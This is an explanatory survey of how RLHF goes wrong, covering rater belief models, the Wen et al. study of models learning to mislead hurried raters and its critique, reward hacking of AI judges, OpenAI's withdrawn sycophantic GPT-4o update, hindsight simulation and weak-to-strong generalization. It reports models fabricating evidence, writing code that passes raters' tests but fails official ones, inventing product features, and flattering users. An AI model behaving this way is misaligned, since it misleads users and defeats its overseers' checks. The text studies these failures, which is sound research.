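People don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that raters think in terms of features, such as whether the hand holds the ball and how jerkily it moves. Each feature $i$ has a true strength $f_i$, a strength $b_i$ that the rater believes it has, and a weight $w_i$ for how much the rater likes it:

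$$\text{true value}=\sum_i f_i w_i,\qquad \text{believed value}=\sum_i b_i w_i$$

Suppose a rater values one clip at 5, believing it shows a smooth grasp, and another at 3, believing it shows a jerky one. If developers know these beliefs, they can work out that grasping is worth 5 and jerkiness −2. This works even if the hand never touched the ball in either clip, because the rater was still judging grasps. The developers can then give a smooth fake grasp its correct value of 0.

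But the raters' beliefs must vary enough. If every clip looked like a jerky grasp, developers would learn only that jerkiness and grasping together are worth 3. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that raters believe they have seen.

The method assumes that values add up across features and that developers know which features raters use and what raters believe about each observation. Lang and Forré point out that nobody has a full list of the features that matter to a person. They show that developers could use a broader belief model, as long as it can represent every set of values and judgements that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. A broader model is more likely to include the right features, but it has more weights to determine, so it usually needs more varied observations.

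Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large pretrained model. Researchers can already find patterns in a language model's internal activity that correspond to concepts people understand, and Lang and Forré hope simple combinations of them would match the features raters use. They have not tested this.

### Beliefs about what the policy can do

Even a rater who can see everything in a clip has to guess what the policy will do later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road far from it. A rater watches a clip of each, and the car drives safely in both. The short road is better if the trained car will drive perfectly. But if the car will copy the clip imperfectly, or make mistakes afterwards, choosing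 the short road could lead it to drive off the cliff.

In standard models, raters judge either what happened in the clip or how good each action would be if the policy acted perfectly afterward. Dandekar and colleagues instead assume that raters imagine how capable the policy will be and judge each action by how well a policy that capable would do after taking it. Suppose a risky action leads to either a win or an equally large loss, while a safe one leads to neither. The risky action is worth taking only if the policy will win more than half the time, so raters who overestimate the policy may choose the risky action when the safe one is better.

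The researchers tested this with simulated raters and a policy that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. The policy moved at random some of the time, and the raters made different assumptions about how often. When half of its moves were random, the policy scored −7.36 with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who assumed it had perfect control. When it did have perfect control, it scored 7.92 with raters who knew this and 3.47 with raters who thought half of its moves were random. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness tested. At the fourth, 10% random moves, the policy scored higher with raters who assumed perfect control than with raters whose beliefs were accurate (3.11 against 1.47).

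In one study, some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed the car driving faster, in a way that would be dangerous if done imperfectly, and the other showed it driving more cautiously.

Participants who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who watched no introductory video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. The researchers analysed 46 from each group, using only answers in which participants were extremely confident.

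A crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. To check that the videos had changed beliefs about the car, the researchers asked viewers which skills it should learn, and GPT-4 rated the answers. Those who had seen the crash showed more concern about safety in their answers. This supports the researchers' explanation, but it doesn't prove that beliefs about the car caused the different choices.

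Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the policy's known limits and showing them examples of its current behaviour before they vote. The examples must be representative, because a developer could manipulate the votes with a misleading selection. A few clips of the robot hand from a second camera could have taught raters that many apparent grasps were fake. Raters would then have been less confident, but if they voted only on clips from the first camera, they would still have given the same value to real and fake grasps that looked alike.

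### Information or another assumption

A belief model adds information only if developers learn about raters' beliefs from something other than the votes. In the NumPy example, a silent log is worth 1.5 both to a rater who gives a quiet success a 10% chance and values it at 6, and to one who gives it a 50% chance and values it at 2. Both raters would vote the same way, so developers can't tell from the votes which belief a rater holds.

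Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred values. But even a small error can change which policy looks best. If developers assumed a 15% chance instead of 10%, they would value a quiet success at about 4.3. Trying quietly would then seem worth about 2.2, less than the 2.5 for the long log, and training would again select the wrong policy.

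Standard RLHF also makes an assumption about raters' beliefs, which is that they know exactly what happened. When developers know this is false, a rough model of what raters believe may be an improvement, but developers need some way to test it. For example, they could ask raters whether they think the hand is holding the ball, or record what was on each rater's screen.

Existing datasets offer little help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that they typically contain prompts, answers and choices, but no direct measure of the rater's state or of what the rater had seen before. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar problem in conversations, where a language model receives a user's words and clicks but not the user's beliefs and goals. Its method estimates such hidden states with a learned model,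 so the results depend partly on that model's accuracy.

Even a perfect belief model would recover only the raters' standards. It could show that they value a real grasp, but not whether the hand is holding the ball in a particular clip. Developers could get that fact from the simulator, which tracks the position of every object. In the real world, they would need a second camera, a sensor or some other evidence that the raters did not have.

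## Hurried raters of reading answers and program code

Unlike the people who judged the robot hand, the raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had the evidence they needed on their screens, but only a few minutes to use it. The experiment tested whether RLHF would make a model better at reading and programming tasks or only better at convincing such raters. It used small models that are now several generations old.

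### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. The model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

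For reading, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question. For programming, they hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers had already dismissed ten people from each group for careless or uncritical work in a practice round, and they paid more for correct verdicts.

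In each task, the raters judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether each answer came from before or after RLHF. They stated how confident they were that each answer was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

### Where the rewards came from

These raters' verdicts were used only to test the models, not to train them. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. A general one learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena, and a task-specific one learned from 8,525 judgements by people who had no time limit and rated answers and arguments like those in the test.

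The programming task had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of the problem's own tests. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

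The experiment therefore tests whether a policy trained on a flawed reward can also mislead people with similar weaknesses, not what happens when a model trains on hurried raters' own votes.

### More approval, little more correctness

Raters approved more answers after RLHF in all three setups, but the share of correct answers barely rose.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
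|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so harder questions can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, raters made more errors than they would have by tossing a coin. Part of this comes from the scoring, which counted an unsure rater as rejecting the answer even if it was right.

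The error rate rose for most raters, so a few gullible ones don't explain the results either. It rose for 71% of raters on reading with the task-specific reward, 76% on reading with the general reward and 90% on programming. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten raters (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each reading setup).

### How wrong answers became more convincing

Before RLHF, many of the model's wrong answers were easy to spot. It might start by arguing for one option and end by arguing for the other, or cite invented evidence irrelevant to the question. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence sounded relevant. One rater accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up.

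The programs changed in a similar way. Before RLHF, a wrong program usually failed the first test that a rater wrote. After RLHF, wrong programs could pass all of a rater's three to five tests and still fail many of the official ones. They were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that raters looked for first. In one case, the rater easily found the error in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests. The trained model's program for the same problem passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test the rater tried.

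The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

### Too little knowledge, too little time or misleading outputs

Raters might make mistakes because they don't know enough, don't have time to apply what they know, or are misled by the output. The experiment can separate these explanations for the increase in errors, but not for the errors raters were already making.

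The model's outputs changed between the two versions, but the pool of raters and the time limits stayed the same, so neither the raters' knowledge nor the time they had can have caused the increase by itself. Raters didn't put less effort into judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on reading answers from both versions, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

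Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. So the increase depended on the reward and wasn't a side effect of reinforcement learning in general.

The errors before RLHF are harder to explain. For reading, lack of time is the most likely cause, because people without a time limit had found the right answers. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,800 words, so finishing it in three minutes would mean reading more than 1,200 words a minute. In programming, a student who writes only simple tests may lack time or may not know which harder tests to write. Wen and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of time and expertise because they had no group of raters with more of either.

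Time pressure may also have made the misleading outputs more effective. A rater with an hour could catch an invented quotation by looking for it in the passage. Raters who don't check have to go by how an answer sounds. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and reported an overwhelming mental load. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that time pressure encourages such shortcuts, and recommend pay that doesn't penalise careful work.

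### Reward models that never saw the passage

The main criticism of the experiment is that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found this by examining the code, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The models scored each argument from only its text, the question and the two options, so they could reward it for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage.

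The policy received only the start of each passage, because the code cut the text to fit a limit of 482 tokens. When the critics had GPT-4o compare the short and full versions, it classified about 86–88% of the short ones as lacking enough information to settle the answer. Policies they trained with the original code chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

A model in this position can't work out most of the answers, so it is no surprise that correctness barely rose. Chandna and colleagues consider the shortened texts and limited information major bugs that a company would try to fix. Wen and colleagues told them that both were part of the design, because real human evaluators also work with shortened texts and limited information. The critics object that the paper never mentions these choices, though a table in its appendix does show that the reward models' inputs left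 out the passage.

The comparison with real raters is only partly convincing, because a person with three minutes can at least search the passage for a key sentence, and the reward models could not. The reward models therefore had less information than the raters they were meant to imitate.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup that used the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time accuracy rose to more than 70% as the reward increased.

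In another run, the critics kept the new model and instructions but removed the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain why the policy didn't learn to answer correctly. They can't fully explain why accuracy fell when the critics ran the original code, although the critics say in their summary that they do.

The critics didn't repeat the test with human raters, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining wrong answers would be more convincing than before. They also didn't rerun the other two setups. The programming setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But its reward depended on running the program, so the criticism applies less to the programming result.

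The human results still show that models trained on these rewards misled people who had the passage in front of them. The critique makes it less certain how often this would happen with a reward that a careful developer would use. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval can encourage misleading answers, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

### Newer models and AI judges

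More recent experiments have found that approval can rise without accuracy when the judge sees the whole problem and solution, but they used AI judges, whose weaknesses may differ from people's. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model about as capable as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy improved at first and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising and its verdicts became less reliable.

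When the researchers weakened the judge further, the decline came sooner. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions also made things worse, because it chose solutions for reasons other than correctness. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern in small models, and better judges accepted fewer of the wrong answers.

An answer can mislead without containing outright errors. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of a model's answers that received the top rating rose sharply after RLHF, to more than 80%. In a test with a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and literally true but misleading statements.

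### Conditions for paid raters

According to a Bloomberg report described in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, people paid to rate answers from Google's earlier chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes for each. In a Guardian article quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a rater for Google's Gemini models said her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words. In a survey of data workers by CWA, a US trade union, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

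Raters may also have to judge subjects they don't know. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* described a TechCrunch report on new instructions for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. Contractors could previously skip a prompt if they lacked important expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new instructions, they were not to skip prompts that required specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better qualified.

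Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that the change needn't make Gemini less accurate because raters were to judge only what they understood. It added that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its algorithms. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes a similar statement from 2025.

By Google's account, this case is about testing models, so it isn't direct evidence about RLHF. The same problem could arise in training, though, because a single overall score doesn't show which parts of an answer the rater understood. The contractors' notes could help if developers keep and use them, but the reports don't say whether Google did.

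### Adding more ratings of the same kind

When most raters are likely to make the same mistake, collecting more of their ratings makes the majority's verdict less accurate. Before RLHF with the task-specific reward, each rater had on average a 41.0% chance of approving a wrong answer, so if three raters judged it independently, a majority would approve it about 37% of the time. After RLHF, each rater's chance was 65.1%, and a majority would approve it about 72% of the time with three raters and 77% with five.

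In programming, a single rater approved a wrong program 47.9% of the time after RLHF. A majority of three would do so about 47% of the time, so adding two raters would reduce the error by only about one percentage point. These calculations treat all wrong answers as equally convincing. In practice, some would mislead nearly everyone and others hardly anyone, and extra raters would help only with those that mislead fewer than half.

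A reward model trained on more of these votes would learn the majority's mistakes more precisely. The developers might not notice, because the raters' approval would be rising. They would do better to spend part of the budget on a smaller number of careful checks, or on helping raters find the errors. Wen and colleagues could measure the problem only because full sets of program tests and readers without a time limit had already established which answers were right.

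## The GPT-4o update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

People ask chatbots questions that no set of tests can settle, such as whether to open a café or apologise after a quarrel, and their own ratings of the answers may be the only feedback available. OpenAI used ratings from ordinary users when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. Users who tried the update before its release liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

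Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is untrue or unwarranted. A sycophantic answer needn't contain an error that a careful rater could find, unlike the wrong answers that misled hurried raters. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how one user jokingly asked the model for its opinion of a plan to open a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the plan had potential.

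### A new reward from users' thumbs

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of its users and added more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases. It didn't blame any one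 change. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how a useful signal can do harm when it is combined with another. Suppose a candid answer about the café scores 8 on the main reward and 3 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs ratings 0.1, the candid answer wins by 7.5 to 6.3. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.0, although both answers' scores on each signal are the same as before.

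### What the tests missed and the testers noticed

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions without involving users. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product, by giving the update to a small number of users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and how much people used ChatGPT. These results were good too. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

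The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback. If users give flattery a thumbs-up in the training data, they will probably do the same in a test.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaved, which it calls a "vibe check". Some said the model felt slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

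By then, OpenAI had written in its Model Spec, a public document on model behavior, that its models should avoid sycophancy. Its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of this affected the scores that decided the release, and the company had no measurement of how much more sycophantic the new version was.

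It is less clear how precisely the testers had described the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. If the employees are right, though, this knowledge wasn't purely tacit, because some staff could say what was wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers in its decision.

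OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the restored version, from late March, among them.

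The complaints that led OpenAI to reverse the update came from its most vocal users. They don't show that the people in the A/B test had changed their minds, or that most users disliked the update. Finding that out would require asking the same people twice.

### Advice before and after its consequences

OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The two can differ because the quality of advice depends on its results. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict those results, and the advice itself can distort the prediction.

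Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish between value in foresight and value in hindsight. In simplified form, with $U(s)$ as the value of an outcome $s$ to the user,

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\sum_s b(s)\,U(s),\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\sum_s p(s)\,U(s)$$

where $b(s)$ is the probability that the user gives the outcome after reading the answer, and $p(s)$ is a probability that doesn't depend on how persuasive the answer was.

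Suppose a successful café is worth 10 to its owner and a failed one −10, and the real chance of success is 20%. Opening it is worth −6 on average. A flattering answer convinces the user that the chance is 70%, so the plan seems worth 4. A candid answer persuades the user to drop the idea, which is worth 0. The user rates the flattering answer higher today but would reverse that ranking in two years.

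This resembles the case of the assistant that hid its failed installation, but that failure had already happened and the log did not show it. Here the user may have read every word and still not know how things will turn out.

### A shopping assistant judged in hindsight

Developers can't wait two years for each rating or let people lose their savings to get one. Liang and colleagues therefore propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which a language model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result. The rater sees this simulated outcome before giving feedback.

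They tested the idea mainly on a shopping chatbot. A customer chooses between three products and has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a list of each product's features, which the customer can't see. For training, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and simulated the outcome. It also acted as the AI judge, choosing the better of two shops' service in 10,000 comparisons. For immediate feedback, the judge received only the conversation. For hindsight feedback, it was also told whether the product the customer bought met the requirement.

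The researchers scored each purchase by its true value to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the two televisions with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

The chatbot learned from immediate feedback to invent product features. In one conversation, it recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its list didn't specify the resolution. When Liang and colleagues trained the small model Llama 2 7B on immediate feedback, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average true value fell to −0.71. When they trained it on feedback given with hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the true value was 0.18.

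They then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of another small model, Llama 3 8B. Each person received a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
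|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a trial that stopped there would have given a developer no reason to choose the more honest chatbot. The participants wanted the required feature all along, but their first ratings couldn't reflect that they hadn't got it.

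These people tested the chatbots but did not supply the training feedback. They also weren't spending their own money, and the "consequence" was a message a few minutes later. The study shows that ratings improve when people learn a relevant fact, but not how people judge advice about a job or a marriage after living with the result.

### When the simulator is wrong

For a television, the simulator only had to look up a feature in a list, but for a café it would have to forecast how the business would do, perhaps no better than the user could. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes do less damage than a rater's, because the chatbot's answer can't influence them. As evidence, they report that when they replaced the simulator with the much weaker Llama 2 7B, the model they were training, the true value was still positive, at 0.12 instead of 0.18.

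But even if a chatbot can't cause the simulator to make mistakes, training can still reward it for using mistakes that the simulator already makes. If the simulator wrongly puts the café's chance of success at 60%, opening it seems to be worth 2, and training again favours encouragement. Running the simulation a thousand times would only repeat the error. The shopping test hardly addresses this problem, since the correct outcomes were on file.

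The simulation must also run for long enough. If the value of each further step into the future shrinks by a factor $\gamma$, and the value of any one step varies by at most $R$, then consequences beyond the first $N$ steps can change the comparison between two answers by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=1$, this limit is 9 for $N=0$, about 3.1 for $N=10$ and 0.05 for $N=50$. A long enough simulation therefore leaves little out, but the calculation assumes the simulated steps are right.

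Even seeing the true outcome may not tell the rater enough. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight named only a $950 dishwasher, leaving out a suitable one at $770. The customer would have found that the $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks and been satisfied. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of their method, which showed the rater only what happened with the chosen product. They also tried giving the rater full information, but outside a simulation nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out.

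### Hearts, thumbs and regret

Two studies show what information real users' quick reactions contain. In the first, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained Meta's chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can add to an answer. Only about one answer in 1,000 receives one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the hearts and combined its predictions with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

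They compared the resulting chatbots in an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. Giving the hearts a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%, from about 10 to 13 hearts per 10,000 answers. The score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. The chatbots became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the larger weight, which sometimes said it turn after turn to users who hadn't finished.

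Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. But the model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so predicting hearts even more accurately would not have made the chatbot more truthful.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were slightly more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. They suggest training on longer-term signals such as retention. But users in OpenAI's trial came back more often to the version that OpenAI later withdrew. Users may return because the advice worked out well or because they enjoy the conversation.

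The second study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It used a language model to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or replace the user's own moral judgements and personal decisions. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

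The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with such signs had far fewer thumbs-up than average, partly because regret was itself one of the signs. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average approval, and most expressed no regret. Delayed feedback can therefore correct a rating only if the person recognises what went wrong.

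Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each and had the reward model pick the best. The chosen answers took over the user's judgement about as often as the average answer did. So the reward model didn't favour such answers, as users apparently did, but it didn't select against them either.

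### Sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI has since developed ways to measure its testers' concern and train on it. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release if staff have a bad impression of the model, even when A/B tests look good. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that the system card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, describes a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than its predecessor.

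Models of that period still took users' side more readily than people did. A study led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, published in *Science* in 2026, tested 11 models, including GPT-5. The researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases. In experiments with 2,405 people, sycophantic answers about a conflict made participants less willing to apologise, yet they preferred the sycophantic models. A co-author said in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that making the wording more neutral made no difference. Checking tone alone could therefore miss the problem.

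A single score does not cover every form of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through the stages of training, with separate tests for giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing a user's opinions and protecting a user's self-image.

Some people still preferred GPT-4o after long experience with both it and GPT-5. Users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and some protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By OpenAI's count, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day. Their loyalty does not show whether they valued its warmth for good reasons or had not noticed how its tendency to agree with them harmed them.

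## Strong models trained on unreliable labels

Hurried or flattered raters give some wrong labels, but a model trained on those labels won't necessarily repeat every mistake, because it may have learned the right answers in pretraining. A patient comparing two leaflets about a medicine, for example, might miss a dangerous drug interaction and vote against the leaflet that warns of it. If a language model has read about the interaction many times and the patient's other votes favour accurate leaflets, training might still teach it to prefer the leaflet with the warning.

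### Students that beat their supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea with a small language model in place of the rater. They wanted to learn how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They first fine-tuned the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, some of them wrongly, and the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

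In almost every setting, the student was more accurate than its supervisor, which it could not have been if it had only imitated the supervisor. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalization.

To measure the improvement, they also trained the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy serves as a ceiling, an estimate of what the student could achieve with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

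$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 60%. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%.

A student with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 60% can still copy most of its supervisor's mistakes. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. The supervisor answers 60 correctly, and the same student trained on correct labels would answer 80 correctly. A PGR of 60% then means the student answers 72 correctly. If it keeps all 60 of the supervisor's correct answers, it corrects 12 of the 40 mistakes and repeats the other 28.

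Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. For reward modelling, it had to predict which of several chatbot answers a human rater had preferred. The data for this task came from OpenAI's training data for ChatGPT's reward models.

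| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

Reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF may work poorly for models that surpass their raters. They did not determine why results varied so much across tasks. Pretraining may teach a model less about what particular raters will choose than about common sense or sentiment. The Reddit story results fit this explanation, since an AI judge not trained on readers' votes predicted those votes poorly.

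### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary training rewards the student for matching every label, including the wrong ones. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 in the language tasks, compared with training to the end, but identifying the peak required the correct answers.

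The researchers then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. On language tasks with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student also copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. The term slightly hurt performance when the student was small, presumably because a small student's predictions were less reliable.

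Training a series of models, each slightly larger than the last and each labelling examples for the next, helped in chess but not in reward modelling. Training the student first to write the answers in the dataset, without showing it which ones raters preferred, raised the PGR for reward modelling by roughly 10–20 points. However, some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so they may have carried extra information about quality.

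### Instructions that raters rarely judged

Nearly two years before it published that experiment, OpenAI had reported that feedback could affect tasks it hardly covered. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT almost entirely on English instructions. Programming and other languages made up a tiny share of the data, and OpenAI told raters to skip examples they lacked the expertise to judge. Yet InstructGPT could write a story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece and answer questions about code.

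GPT-3, the model InstructGPT was trained from, could do such things too, but only with more careful prompting. When asked for the frog story, it produced more requests for stories. So the ability came from pretraining, and the feedback seems to have taught the model to carry out requests, whatever language they are in.

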